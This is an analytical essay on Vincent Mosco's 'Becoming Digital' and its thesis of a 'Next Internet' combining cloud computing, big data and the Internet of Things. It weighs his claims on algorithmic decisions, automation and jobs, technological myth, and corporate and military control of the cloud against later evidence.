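# Vincent Mosco's "Becoming Digital" and the idea of the Next Internet

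## The book and what it means by the Next Internet

Vincent Mosco's *Becoming Digital* (2017) is a short book for general readers about cloud computing, big data analytics and the Internet of Things. Mosco, a sociologist, argued that these technologies were merging into a single system, which he called the Next Internet, and that this system was "accelerating the decline of a democratic, decentralized, and open-source Internet". He wrote that companies and governments were using it mainly to turn more of life into something for sale and to extend military power. He thought political action could redirect the same technologies towards democracy and equality, and the book ends with a proposal to run them as a public utility, like water or electricity.

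### Mosco and the origin of the book

Mosco (1948–2024) grew up in a tenement in Manhattan's Little Italy, according to the family obituary that Carleton University published. He finished a doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1975, with a dissertation on the regulation of American broadcasting. His supervisor was Daniel Bell, author of *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society*. Mosco held a research post in the Carter White House's telecommunications policy office and several teaching jobs in the United States before moving to Canada in 1984, where he taught at Queen's and Carleton universities. He wrote or edited 27 books.

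Mosco's field was the political economy of communication, the study of how power relations shape the production, distribution and use of communication. Scholars in this field ask who owns a medium, who works for it and what its owners sell. Fuchs describes an early example in *Vincent Mosco’s Critical-Humanist Political Economy of Communication*. In 1982 Mosco wrote a book on videotex, a system that delivered text and services to home screens over telephone lines. Its promoters promised that people would learn, shop and bank from the living room. Mosco contrasted that promise with corporate control of the American systems and the data the corporations could gather on users. He also attacked the "post-industrial" outlook associated with his old supervisor. *Becoming Digital* applies much the same method to newer technology. It combines political economy with cultural studies, which Mosco used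 to examine the stories people tell about technology.

Mosco developed the idea of a Next Internet over about three years. His *To the Cloud* (2014) has chapters on the history, marketing and dangers of cloud computing and a last one on big data, but none on the Internet of Things. Sullivan (2014), reviewing the book, praised its treatment of pollution, privacy and lost technical jobs, which *Becoming Digital* also covers. Mosco added the Internet of Things in articles from 2016 and 2017. The fullest definitions are in *After the Internet* (Mosco, 2016). He restated the argument for a wider public in *The impact of the Next Internet on privacy, jobs and the environment*, published by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, and ended it by mentioning that he was working on another book. He also tried out the theme in lectures in Ottawa, Shanghai and Chengdu.

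Mosco's claim about the Next Internet became stronger over time. In the 2016 article, he thought it "presumptuous" to map the new system precisely and granted that it still resembled the old one. A year later, he wrote of a "post-Internet world".

### Three technologies, one system

Cloud computing supplies storage, software and processing on demand, usually for a fee, from large remote data centres. Gmail and Dropbox are familiar examples. Sullivan describes the forms that Mosco distinguished in 2014. A customer can rent computing capacity and run its own software there, run its application on a provider's ready-made platform, or use the provider's software over the network. The customer controls less of the system with each successive form. Mosco compared the data centre to a factory more than a warehouse because its owners process the data they store, turning weather data into forecasts,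 for example, or crime data into plans for deploying police.

Big data analytics is the statistical analysis of very large data sets to find correlations and make predictions. In Mosco's example, Facebook relates what its users "like" to their views and tastes, builds profiles, and sells advertisers the chance to target those users. He saw little in the technique that would surprise a social scientist, but he worried about relying on it alone, a habit he called "digital positivism".

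The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects, machines and bodies fitted with networked sensors and processors. These can transmit data about what is inside a refrigerator or how well a robotic arm is working. According to Mosco, this network mainly links objects, whereas the older one mainly linked people.

Each of these existed separately, so the case for a single system depends on how they reinforce one another. Sensors produce far more readings than a small device can store, which creates demand for data centres. Pooling the readings in one place makes large-scale analysis practical. Mosco cited a comment in *Nature* that put a genomics project at six weeks in the cloud, compared with six months on university servers. Analysis gives the stored readings commercial value, which is a reason to install more sensors. This cycle was far from complete when Mosco wrote. He quoted the consultancy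 McKinsey on an oil rig with 30,000 sensors whose operators examined only 1 percent of the data, mostly to catch faults. The industry saw the other 99 percent as something it could still sell.

A fitness watch illustrates the whole circuit. A sensor reads the wearer's pulse through the night, and the watch sends the readings through a phone to the manufacturer's data centre, which pools them with those of several million other wearers. Analysts compare the pooled readings with records of who later fell ill. If they find that people with a fast resting pulse and short sleep make heart-related insurance claims at one and a half times the average rate, their software gives every wearer who fits the pattern a risk score of 1.5. An insurer buys the score and raises the wearer's premium, or offers a discount to customers who agree to wear a watch and keep their score down. The discount leads more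 people to wear watches, which provides more data for the next round of analysis.

This is what Mosco meant by commodification, turning something such as personal data into a product to be sold. After selling the watch, the company sold a prediction about its wearer. That prediction may be wrong, since the wearer's pulse might be fast because of a medicine. Mosco documented some steps in this process better than others. Čančar (2018), reviewing *Becoming Digital* for a Croatian sociology journal, reports that the second chapter describes Apple's watches sending body readings to the cloud. The insurer's part was still mostly a prospect. Mosco wrote in 2016 of what insurance companies "will be able to" do, and in the book's first chapter he called them eager to sharpen their predictive models.

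In the circuit, data also travel to a centre for analysis, but this may become less common. The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) estimates that fewer than 1 percent of connected devices had a dedicated AI processor at the end of 2025, so demanding analysis still happens elsewhere. The firm expects that share to rise fast, because machines that must react immediately cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre. If a watch calculated the risk score itself and sent no data away, the manufacturer would have much less to sell.

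### From logging on to living among sensors

Mosco called the merger of the three a "genuine ontological shift", ontology being the study of what kinds of things exist. People used the original Internet by logging on through a separate device, a computer or a phone. The Next Internet's networks sit inside objects, and in some cases bodies, and stay connected whether or not anyone is paying attention. He concluded that the divide between human and computer was becoming an anachronism.

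This combines two claims, and the evidence for them is unequal. The claim that people no longer need to log on is plainly true of anyone who walks past a networked camera. Mosco's own example was a General Electric light bulb with sensors, which could watch a street as a security camera does, without the consent of the people there. When people had to log on, they at least knew at that moment that they were using a network and could decline. Losing that moment matters for privacy, whatever one thinks about ontology.

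The claim that humans and machines are merging is harder to accept. Mosco's most vivid case is a Swedish firm whose employees had chips placed under their skin. According to Čančar's account of the book, the chips opened doors and files and replaced passwords, which a key card can also do. The chip gives an employer more control because it is harder to leave at home, but it does not make the employee a different kind of being.

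The Web, Web 2.0 and Web3 are also used as names for what comes after the Internet or runs on top of it, but they mean different things. The Web is the body of linked pages that people read with a browser. It is only one use of the Internet, since a thermostat can report to a data centre without any web page being involved. Web 2.0 was a mid-2000s label for sites that rely on what their users post, such as YouTube and Wikipedia. It described people using screens, though the data they left behind became raw material for the analytics Mosco wrote about. Web3, a term that the programmer Gavin Wood coined in 2014, is a programme for moving control of data and money onto blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly. Its supporters want to decentralise the network, whereas Mosco described a network that was becoming more centralised.

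The concept closest to the Next Internet is ubiquitous computing, an idea of Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. In a 1991 essay, Weiser imagined computers so common and so well fitted to their surroundings that people would stop noticing them. Mosco himself used the phrase "ubiquitous computing" in 2016, and his image in the book of digital technology withdrawing "into the woodwork of life" is close to Weiser's. Weiser was mainly interested in what such computers would be like to use, and Mosco's term adds the question of who would own the data centres they connect to.

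### Is it a new Internet?

An engineer would object that the Next Internet has not replaced the existing one, because its data centres, phones and smart refrigerators exchange data by the same basic protocols as before. Even the specialised protocols sit on top of older ones. IoT Analytics lists two standards from 2014, MQTT and CoAP, that helped industrial devices go online. MQTT normally runs over TCP, which also carries e-mail, and CoAP came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the Internet's standards.

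Mosco could answer that he was never talking about protocols. In the version he wrote for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the original Internet was decentralised because its servers were large and small, public and private, and under many kinds of management. Much of their work then moved into data centres belonging to a few organisations. Radio went through a similar change in the 1920s, when it passed from amateurs to commercial networks. That was a major change even though the physics stayed the same. This is a good defence of "Next Internet" as a name for a new pattern of ownership and use. It doesn't justify "post-Internet", the word in the book's subtitle, since everything Mosco describes still depends on the Internet. The word "open-source" in his thesis is also questionable, because cloud companies run much of their business on Linux, which is open-source. He seems to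 have meant open standards that anyone could build on.

A second difficulty is that the book's first page confuses the Web with the Internet. Google's 2014 celebration marked 25 years since Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the Web. Mosco calls it the Internet's anniversary and writes that the proposal led to the Web "and eventually the Internet", but the Internet came first, and his next sentence dates the first Internet communication to 1969. The 2016 article instead describes the anniversary as that of the first web browser. The confusion matters because a story of decline needs a starting point. Openness on the Web meant that anyone could publish a page, while openness on the Internet meant that any network could join and pass traffic along, so one could decline while the other thrived.

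The argument still holds despite the problem on its opening page if we ignore the anniversary and use the mixed population of servers as the baseline. That description fits both the Internet and the Web in the early 1990s, and it is specific enough to compare with a later date.

The most serious objection rests on Mosco's own account. His first chapter grants that the Department of Defense helped to pay for the early network and that Cold War planning gave it "a tendency to hierarchy and regimentation". If the original network was already military and partly hierarchical, militarisation and central control do not clearly distinguish the Next Internet from it. Mosco also partly credits the military with the early network's decentralisation, because it wanted a network with no centre that could survive a nuclear war. Historians usually trace that aim to Paul Baran's studies at the RAND Corporation,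 while the builders of the ARPANET, the network of 1969, said that they wanted to share scarce computers. On either account, military funding does not always bring central control, so evidence that armies pay for the cloud does not by itself show that the network is becoming more centralised.

The best reply is that Mosco's thesis describes a trend. He described the early network as a mix of conflicting tendencies and said that the commercial Internet kept some of its decentralised elements. His thesis requires only that the balance has since shifted, which can be measured. "Democratic" remains the weakest word in the thesis. By his own account, only people with advanced technical skills could use the Internet for its first twenty years or so, and in 2015 only about 40 percent of the world's population went online at least once a year. The older network let people who could get onto it run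 part of it, which was valuable but fell well short of democracy.

### Reviews, and the growth that Mosco expected

The reviewers did not pursue any of this. Maceviciute (2018), reviewing *Becoming Digital* for the journal *Information Research*, called it "thoughtful and well-written" and liked its mix of abstract concepts and concrete facts. She read it chiefly as an attack on the belief that technological progress is inevitable, and her only doubt was whether anyone would make the effort its remedies require. Marc Kosciejew, who teaches information science at the University of Malta, was equally favourable in *The Next Internet* (ARMA Magazine, 2019) and found the case for a public utility convincing. Both reviews mostly summarise the book, and neither checks its figures.

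Čančar was less enthusiastic. He thought the book carried an important lesson, but he found no new or essential information in it, thought the chapters overlapped in ways that might confuse readers, and expected its data to go out of date quickly. The complaint about new information is a little unfair, since Mosco promises a summary overview in the preface. The overlap is easy to confirm from the table of contents, where the power of the big technology firms comes up in chapter 3, in chapter 5 as "Commercialism and Concentration", and in chapter 6 under a plan to break them up.

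He was right about the data, and the number of connected devices is the clearest case. In 2016 Mosco repeated a forecast that 50 billion of them would join the Next Internet by 2020. He took it from Evans (2011), *The Internet of Things*, a white paper from the network equipment maker Cisco. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things*, the head of Ericsson had given shareholders the same number a year earlier, and in 2012 IBM forecast a trillion. All of these companies stood to gain from the boom they predicted. Mosco warned in the same article about the hyperbole of forecasters looking for business, but he directed that warning at McKinsey and repeated Cisco's figure without any caution.

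Cisco's own later numbers undid it. Cisco counted 18.4 billion networked devices of all kinds in 2018 and expected growth of 9.8 percent a year, which works out at about 22 billion in 2020, less than half the forecast. Recent counts cover the Internet of Things alone:

| Source | End of 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | 21.1 billion | – |
| Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026) | 21 billion | 48 billion in 2035 |
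| GSMA Intelligence's *IoT market outlook to 2035* | – | 40.8 billion in 2030, 52.9 billion in 2035 |

The world would pass 50 billion in about 2034, some fourteen years late, under the more generous forecast, and would still be short of that number in 2035 under the other.

The close agreement on 21 billion is only limited evidence that the figure is right, because counts of devices on mobile networks differ widely. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion, while the research firm Berg Insight counts 4.2 billion, as reported in Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). Berg's figures for three Chinese operators alone total more than 2.9 billion, which exceeds Transforma's worldwide count. Even so, no plausible correction to the count would make the forecast for 2020 accurate.

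The kinds of devices matter as much as their number. Transforma Insights expects the largest groups in 2035 to be stock-keeping devices, above all electronic price labels on shop shelves, and audio and video equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. A smart speaker fits Mosco's picture of life among sensors reasonably well, but a price label collects little data about people. The merger he described happened more slowly than he was told it would, and much of it doesn't involve human bodies.

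Mosco also singled out General Electric, writing in 2016 that the old industrial firm had left banking almost entirely to become "a dominant player" in the Internet of Things. Later in the same article, however, he called it an unknown force, and for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives he called it a wildcard. The company was building Predix, a software platform to collect and analyse data from turbines, engines and other machines, and its chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, had said that it would be among the world's ten largest software firms by 2020. It fell far short of that, and Immelt left in 2017. By April 2024 General Electric had split into separate companies for aerospace, energy and health care, with its digital business inside the energy company.

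Many other platforms failed too. IoT Analytics counted more than 620 competing platforms for the Internet of Things in 2019. By then many buyers doubted that general-purpose platforms were worth the money, and a wave of mergers and withdrawals followed. Amazon and Microsoft owned the leading cloud-based platforms. Mosco had written in 2016 that the dominant firms were constantly encroaching on the specialists in each part of the Next Internet. He thought General Electric might be an exception, but it turned out not to be.

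## Algorithmic decisions, automation and technological myth

Mosco distrusted the analysis of the Next Internet's data at least as much as the devices that collect it. He worried about digital positivism, which treats numbers as if they could be understood without theory, history or context.

### The argument against digital positivism

The correlations that big data analytics finds show only that things rise and fall together. They leave out context, any theory of why the things are linked, and what people mean by their actions. In 2016 Mosco added that analysts either ignore qualitative evidence or translate it poorly into numbers. Decisions based on correlation alone can therefore be wrong in ways that the correlation doesn't reveal.

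Mosco conceded that the method was adequate for simple questions, such as what each demographic group likes, which are the questions advertisers pay to have answered. Buchanan (2014), reviewing *To the Cloud*, gives a harsher version of the criticism, in which correlations prove "absolutely nothing without context". That is too strong, because motor insurers can price the risk of young drivers quite well without a theory of why young people crash more.

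Mosco's main opponent here was Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who published "The End of Theory" in 2008. Galloway, in *Big Bro*, summarises the essay's claim as a reversal in which models no longer revealed the facts of the world, because the data "spoke their truth unassisted". In the second chapter of *Becoming Digital*, Mosco answered that correlation is not causation. Anderson knew this, but argued that correlation was sufficient with enough data. To answer him, Mosco needed a case in which a good correlation, based on a lot of data, still failed.

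Flu forecasting is such a case, although Mosco mentioned it only in passing. The best-known failure was Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were about double the official figures. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google stopped publishing them the next year.

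With 50 million candidate search terms and only a few years of flu seasons, some terms will match by luck or because they are seasonal, as searches for high-school basketball were. People also search for flu when the news frightens them, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that altered what people typed. Mosco would have predicted these failures of context. But Lazer's team also found that combining search data with the health authorities' slightly older counts worked better than using either source alone, so the fault was in relying only on the searches.

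"Positivism" is the wrong word for what Mosco describes. *Positivism and Big Data*, a 2014 blog post, made the same complaint about other critics who used the term. Positivism holds that all knowledge comes from experience, but this doesn't depend on the quantity of data, since a single observation can matter. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s studied closely how theories connect to observations, and would have found Anderson's essay strange. "Empiricism" would be closer to what Mosco meant, and using it would not weaken his argument.

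### Decisions about people

A wrong estimate about a person can lead to the loss of their home or freedom, a more serious harm than the embarrassment a wrong flu estimate causes its makers. Mosco wrote in the book's first chapter that big data, combined with artificial intelligence, could determine whether someone qualifies for a mortgage or an organ transplant, or is likely to commit a crime. The insurer's risk score based on fitness watch data is a similar estimate.

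Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid checked it against the records of 1,000 defendants in a Florida county and found it right about 65 percent of the time. Volunteers recruited online, who read a few lines about each defendant, did roughly as well. So did a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Later work found that the software predicted better than people who, like most judges, didn't learn straight away whether their guesses were right. Together, these results suggest that the software's extra data added very little accuracy, but they don't justify going back to unaided judgement.

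Forecasts of where crime would happen did worse. In 2023 the news site The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported.

The Florida records are also an imperfect check on the program's predictions, because they show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Someone who lives where police patrol heavily is more likely to be caught for the same conduct, so a program could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffends. Mosco's complaint about missing context applies here.

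### Machines that forecast nearly as well as professionals

COMPAS and Google Flu Trends are simple programs by current standards, and the strongest evidence against Mosco comes from much newer ones. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems compete with professional forecasters to predict, for example, how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points.

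The new gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. The near-tie also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

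Other comparisons agree. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, bases the conclusion in its title on a separate test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he had been a public sceptic. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that all these scores can only rank forecasters against one another, because a high hit rate means nothing if the questions are easy.

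This refutes part of what Mosco wrote. His 2016 objection that analysts translate qualitative material badly into numbers no longer holds, because a language model does this well enough to match experts. This also partly supports Anderson, since nobody wrote a theory of elections or car sales into these systems.

But they are a different kind of system from the one Mosco attacked. Google Flu Trends matched one series of numbers with another. A language model learns from text, which is full of history, theories and people's explanations of themselves, and a forecasting bot typically has the model read news about a question before giving a probability. According to de Neufville, the bots now reason through questions as a skilled human forecaster does. This goes well beyond correlating numbers, though it doesn't refute the narrower claim that correlation alone is a bad basis for a decision.

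Success at forecasting does not automatically transfer to mortgages either. Metaculus questions have public answers within months, but when a bank turns down an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have repaid, so the bank's model can keep wrongly rejecting similar applicants.

### Accuracy and the choice of rules

Mosco's second worry was about algorithms, which he described in an interview with Progressive Post, a European policy magazine, as decision rules that "increasingly govern our lives". Better forecasts do not address this worry, because someone still has to choose what a rule is for.

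British liver transplants show how much can depend on that choice. Since 2018 the national transplant service has ranked many patients by a benefit score, which is how long a patient is expected to live with the offered liver minus how long they are expected to live without it. The service adopted the score after simulations suggested that it would save lives. But the score counts only the first five years of survival, even for a 30-year-old who might gain four decades from a transplant. Young patients also tend to survive longer without the operation, which lowers their scores further. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of a young woman who waited while the system ranked others above her.

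Perfect predictions would not have helped her. The five-year limit was partly practical, because longer records were scarce, but it also reflects a judgement about whose years count, and people would still have to make that judgement if they had more data. This part of Mosco's argument gets stronger as the systems improve, because institutions will defer more readily to a score that is usually right. He wanted the public to be able to inspect such rules, which fits with his public utility proposal.

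At work, the employer chooses the rules. Mosco wrote in 2016 that employers were already requiring office staff to wear sensors "on and under the skin", and he gave the Swedish implants as an example of management control. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because the chips were voluntary and the site, Epicenter, was a shared office complex in Stockholm. Mosco was right about the direction of workplace monitoring but wrong, or at least early, about implants. Ordinary software has done far more of the monitoring. In an OECD survey published in 2025, about 90 percent of the American firms surveyed used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate their workers.

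### Jobs

Mosco held two views on whether these systems would take people's jobs as well as being used to monitor their work. The cautious one was that fears of mass unemployment were old and had not been borne out. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, had warned of it in the late 1940s, but it had not happened. Employment had followed gross domestic product, a country's total output, much more closely than it had followed computerisation, a finding Mosco credited to the economic journalist Doug Henwood when writing for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. The Next Internet would also create jobs building data centres and maintaining networked machines.

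The other view was that this time software could replace professionals. He quoted a researcher at the consultancy Gartner who said that the long-run purpose of information technology was to replace the human workforce rather than support it. The Croatian review of *Becoming Digital* reports that Mosco goes further in the fifth chapter and expects most jobs to be automated within decades, with mass unemployment in rich countries.

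The two views can both be true, since one describes the past and the other a possible future. Still, it is odd that Mosco, a critic of relying on correlation alone, relied on the past correlation between employment and output. He offered no reason why it should hold once machines can do much of the work themselves.

The best-known figure Mosco cited came from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, which put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation. Mosco took this to mean that nearly half the workforce was "directly threatened", but Frey and Osborne estimated only how likely it was that each occupation could be automated. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine measures of the skills each job needs,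 such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant an estimated probability above 70 percent that the occupation could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and what employers wanted.

The paper was also an odd source for a claim about knowledge work, because Frey and Osborne put most jobs in management, education, health care and the arts at low risk of automation. Their high-risk group was mainly clerks, drivers, and factory, sales and service workers. Language models have since proved good at much of what professionals do, so in 2026 Mosco's claim looks more accurate than the paper he cited for it.

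Employment has changed less dramatically so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, revised in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Employers were hiring fewer of these young workers rather than dismissing more. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and part of it began before generative AI, so they call their findings early indicators and do not name AI as the cause.

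Two September 2026 papers on new graduates reached different results, partly because they measured different things. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption*, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Their main comparison covers all recent graduates, which can hide problems in a few subjects. The Census paper also attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors, which don't appear in an unemployment rate because a computer science graduate working in a shop is still employed.

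EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment across the economy in October. So far, the evidence fits the cautious half of Mosco's view better, except for people looking for their first job.

### The warning to outsourcing economies

Mosco also repeated a Gartner warning that automation would hit emerging economies hardest, especially India, which did much of the rich world's technology work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, offers a related test. It puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office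 work. Since ChatGPT appeared, it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. Only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers who change jobs move to better-paid roles such as technical support or software.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figures come from the industry, and Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reports that the trade association presents them as evidence that AI helps. The association has reasons to sound optimistic, but the reported growth is nearly 4 percent, and an error large enough to hide a decline seems unlikely.

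Both sets of figures can be right. The worldwide decline began in high-income countries, so American companies may be cutting call centre jobs at home while still sending work to Manila. In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg describes continued growth overseas and quotes an economist who thinks AI is contributing to it. The Philippine category also includes work other than answering telephones. But growth in the total does not rule out job losses from AI, as The Straits Times notes, because hiring might have been faster without it.

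Call centres are an imperfect test of Gartner's warning, which was about technology outsourcing. The signs in that industry are also mixed. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 2 percent of its staff, though its chief executive denied that AI was the reason. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace tasks in both countries. Fifteen years after Gartner's 2011 warning, the outsourcing economies have not collapsed, though growth in some jobs has slowed and there is a good deal of anxiety.

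### The Singularity and things that come alive

Predictions of mass unemployment circulate alongside much more optimistic ones, which Mosco called myths and thought were important to the industry. He used the word for stories that help people cope with rapid change, the inexplicable and the knowledge that they will die, and he insisted that a myth is not simply a falsehood. The idea goes back to *The Digital Sublime* (2004), which, as Buchanan explains, argued that digital technology inspires an almost religious belief in its power to transform life.

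The fourth chapter of *Becoming Digital* covers two such stories. One is the Singularity, by which Mosco meant the full merging of human bodies with machines. Believers expect the merged beings to produce far more, to overcome human conflicts, and perhaps never to die. Many writers on AI instead use the word for a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that humans can no longer follow or control events. The mathematician I. J. Good described that possibility in 1965 without any merging of humans and machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the term, predicted both, which is one reason people confuse them.

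The second myth, of objects brought to life, is older, with versions ranging from Pygmalion's statue to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. Mosco saw a similar story in the marketing of the Internet of Things. He wrote that "today's conjurers" put intelligence into everyday devices, and that this "imagined power" feeds utopian visions that calm people's fears of change.

Under Mosco's definition, a forecast can be a myth and still come true, since people may believe an accurate story because it comforts them. Calling a forecast a myth draws attention to questions such as who is telling the story and what it distracts listeners from, which is useful when a company selling smart refrigerators talks about the future of humanity. But Mosco did not always keep to this definition. The phrase "imagined power" implies that the power isn't real, and in 2016 he listed the Singularity among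 "dreamily hyperbolic" promises, next to nonstop leisure. A reader could easily think he had shown these forecasts to be false, when he had only explained their appeal.

Since 2017, the merging of bodies and machines in the first story has moved slowly, while the intelligence in the second has largely arrived. Brain implants let some people with paralysis control a computer, but this restores a lost ability and is far from creating a new kind of human. De Neufville says he changed his mind about language models partly because they now solve important open problems in mathematics. A household speaker connected to such a model can hold a sensible conversation. The speaker is not alive, but its abilities are no longer "imagined". The Singularity has two meanings, and the one Mosco passed over, in which machines surpass people without merging with them, now looks more plausible.

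Mosco also used the word "myth" for an idea he supported. In the Progressive Post interview, he set three visions against the industry's stories: democracy, social justice and universality. He explicitly called universality a myth. He wanted people to believe in all three visions and act on them, so he cannot have thought that an idea should be dismissed because it was a myth.

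## Corporate and military control of digital infrastructure

Mosco hoped for a universal network, but he thought the Next Internet was coming under the control of a few American companies and the military and intelligence agencies they served. His article for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives covers this under the heading "The corporate-military-data complex". He never set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

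1. Large data centres do the same work more cheaply than small ones, so computing moves to whoever can afford to build them.
2. Those companies are mostly the ones that dominated the old Internet, and they use that position to win the new markets.
3. Military and intelligence agencies buy from these companies and support them, which helps them to fend off competitors.
4. Control of the network therefore passes to companies and security agencies that citizens cannot hold to account.

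### Scale and the cloud market

Shared computing is cheaper partly because customers are busy at different times. If a toy shop needs 100 servers in December and 20 in other months, while a tax-return service needs 100 in April and 20 otherwise, they need 200 in total if each buys its own. A data centre serving both needs only 120. A large centre also gets better prices on equipment and spreads its engineers' pay over more customers. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Market Tracker* lists economies of scale as a key driver of the cloud's growth.

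Mosco cited early studies in which companies that moved to the cloud saved 15 to 20 percent of their IT budgets. These savings are evidence that renting can be cheaper than owning, but they don't show that the biggest provider is cheaper than a provider half its size, the cost advantage that would push the market towards a handful of companies.

In 2016 Mosco put Amazon's share of the cloud market at over a third. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) puts it at 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 19 percent for Microsoft and 16 percent for Google. Most of Amazon's decline came after 2021, when its share was still above 32 percent, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025). The three companies' combined share rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's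 *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and was back at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

Mosco called the industry "highly concentrated", but that depends on how concentration is measured. Competition authorities often square each company's percentage share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The shares that Haranas lists give a score of about 1,360, and the threshold for a highly concentrated market in American guidelines is 1,800. But this score doesn't reflect how slow and expensive it is for a large company to move its data and software to another provider, which gives a provider more power over its existing customers than its market share suggests.

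Amazon's cloud business has grown even as its share of the market has shrunk. The whole market was worth $12 billion a quarter in the year the book came out, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40 Amazon Still Increases its Share* (2017). In the third quarter of 2026, the market reached $168 billion, and Amazon's cloud business alone sold $46 billion.

Leading positions have proved less secure than Mosco expected. Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases*, from about the time he was writing, counts IBM among four companies with well over half the cloud market. IBM now has about 1 percent. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, has 3 percent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have 2 percent each. These newcomers may not last. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas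 that many of them would struggle to make a profit and that he expected mergers. The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell more than 30 percent in October. Anthropic also competes with two of its large investors, Amazon and Google.

### Old giants and a new one

Mosco reported in the book's first chapter that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook became the world's five most valuable companies on August 1, 2016. One industry had never before filled the top five places. The companies held the same places on June 1, 2017, and he concluded that this was "no fluke". Berkshire Hathaway and ExxonMobil had briefly returned to the top five between those dates, but he was right about the trend. PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026) lists Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as the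 leaders at the end of March 2026. Information technology companies made up 36 percent of the value of the top hundred, up from 15 percent in 2016.

To explain how established companies came to lead the new markets, Mosco repeated a suggestion that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were selling cloud services below cost and making up the loss in businesses where they had more market power. Google's accounts are consistent with this, since its cloud division lost money until 2023 while advertising covered the losses. Amazon's accounts are not, because its cloud division earned most of the company's operating profit in 2016. Any subsidy between Amazon's cloud and retail businesses that year would therefore have gone from cloud to retail.

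Mosco's lists of leading companies include none whose main business is chips. This is his largest omission, but an understandable one, because in 2016 Nvidia was still best known for the graphics processors in gaming computers. The same chips turned out to be well suited to training AI. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the company's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Its net income of $65.3 billion exceeded Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue.

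Nvidia's position supports Mosco's claim that power over the network is concentrated, but not his explanation, because Nvidia had no search engine, social network or online shop to build on. It also depends on companies outside the United States. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures its most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. Mosco saw no European challenger to American companies. He was right about cloud services, but every leading cloud company relies indirectly on ASML.

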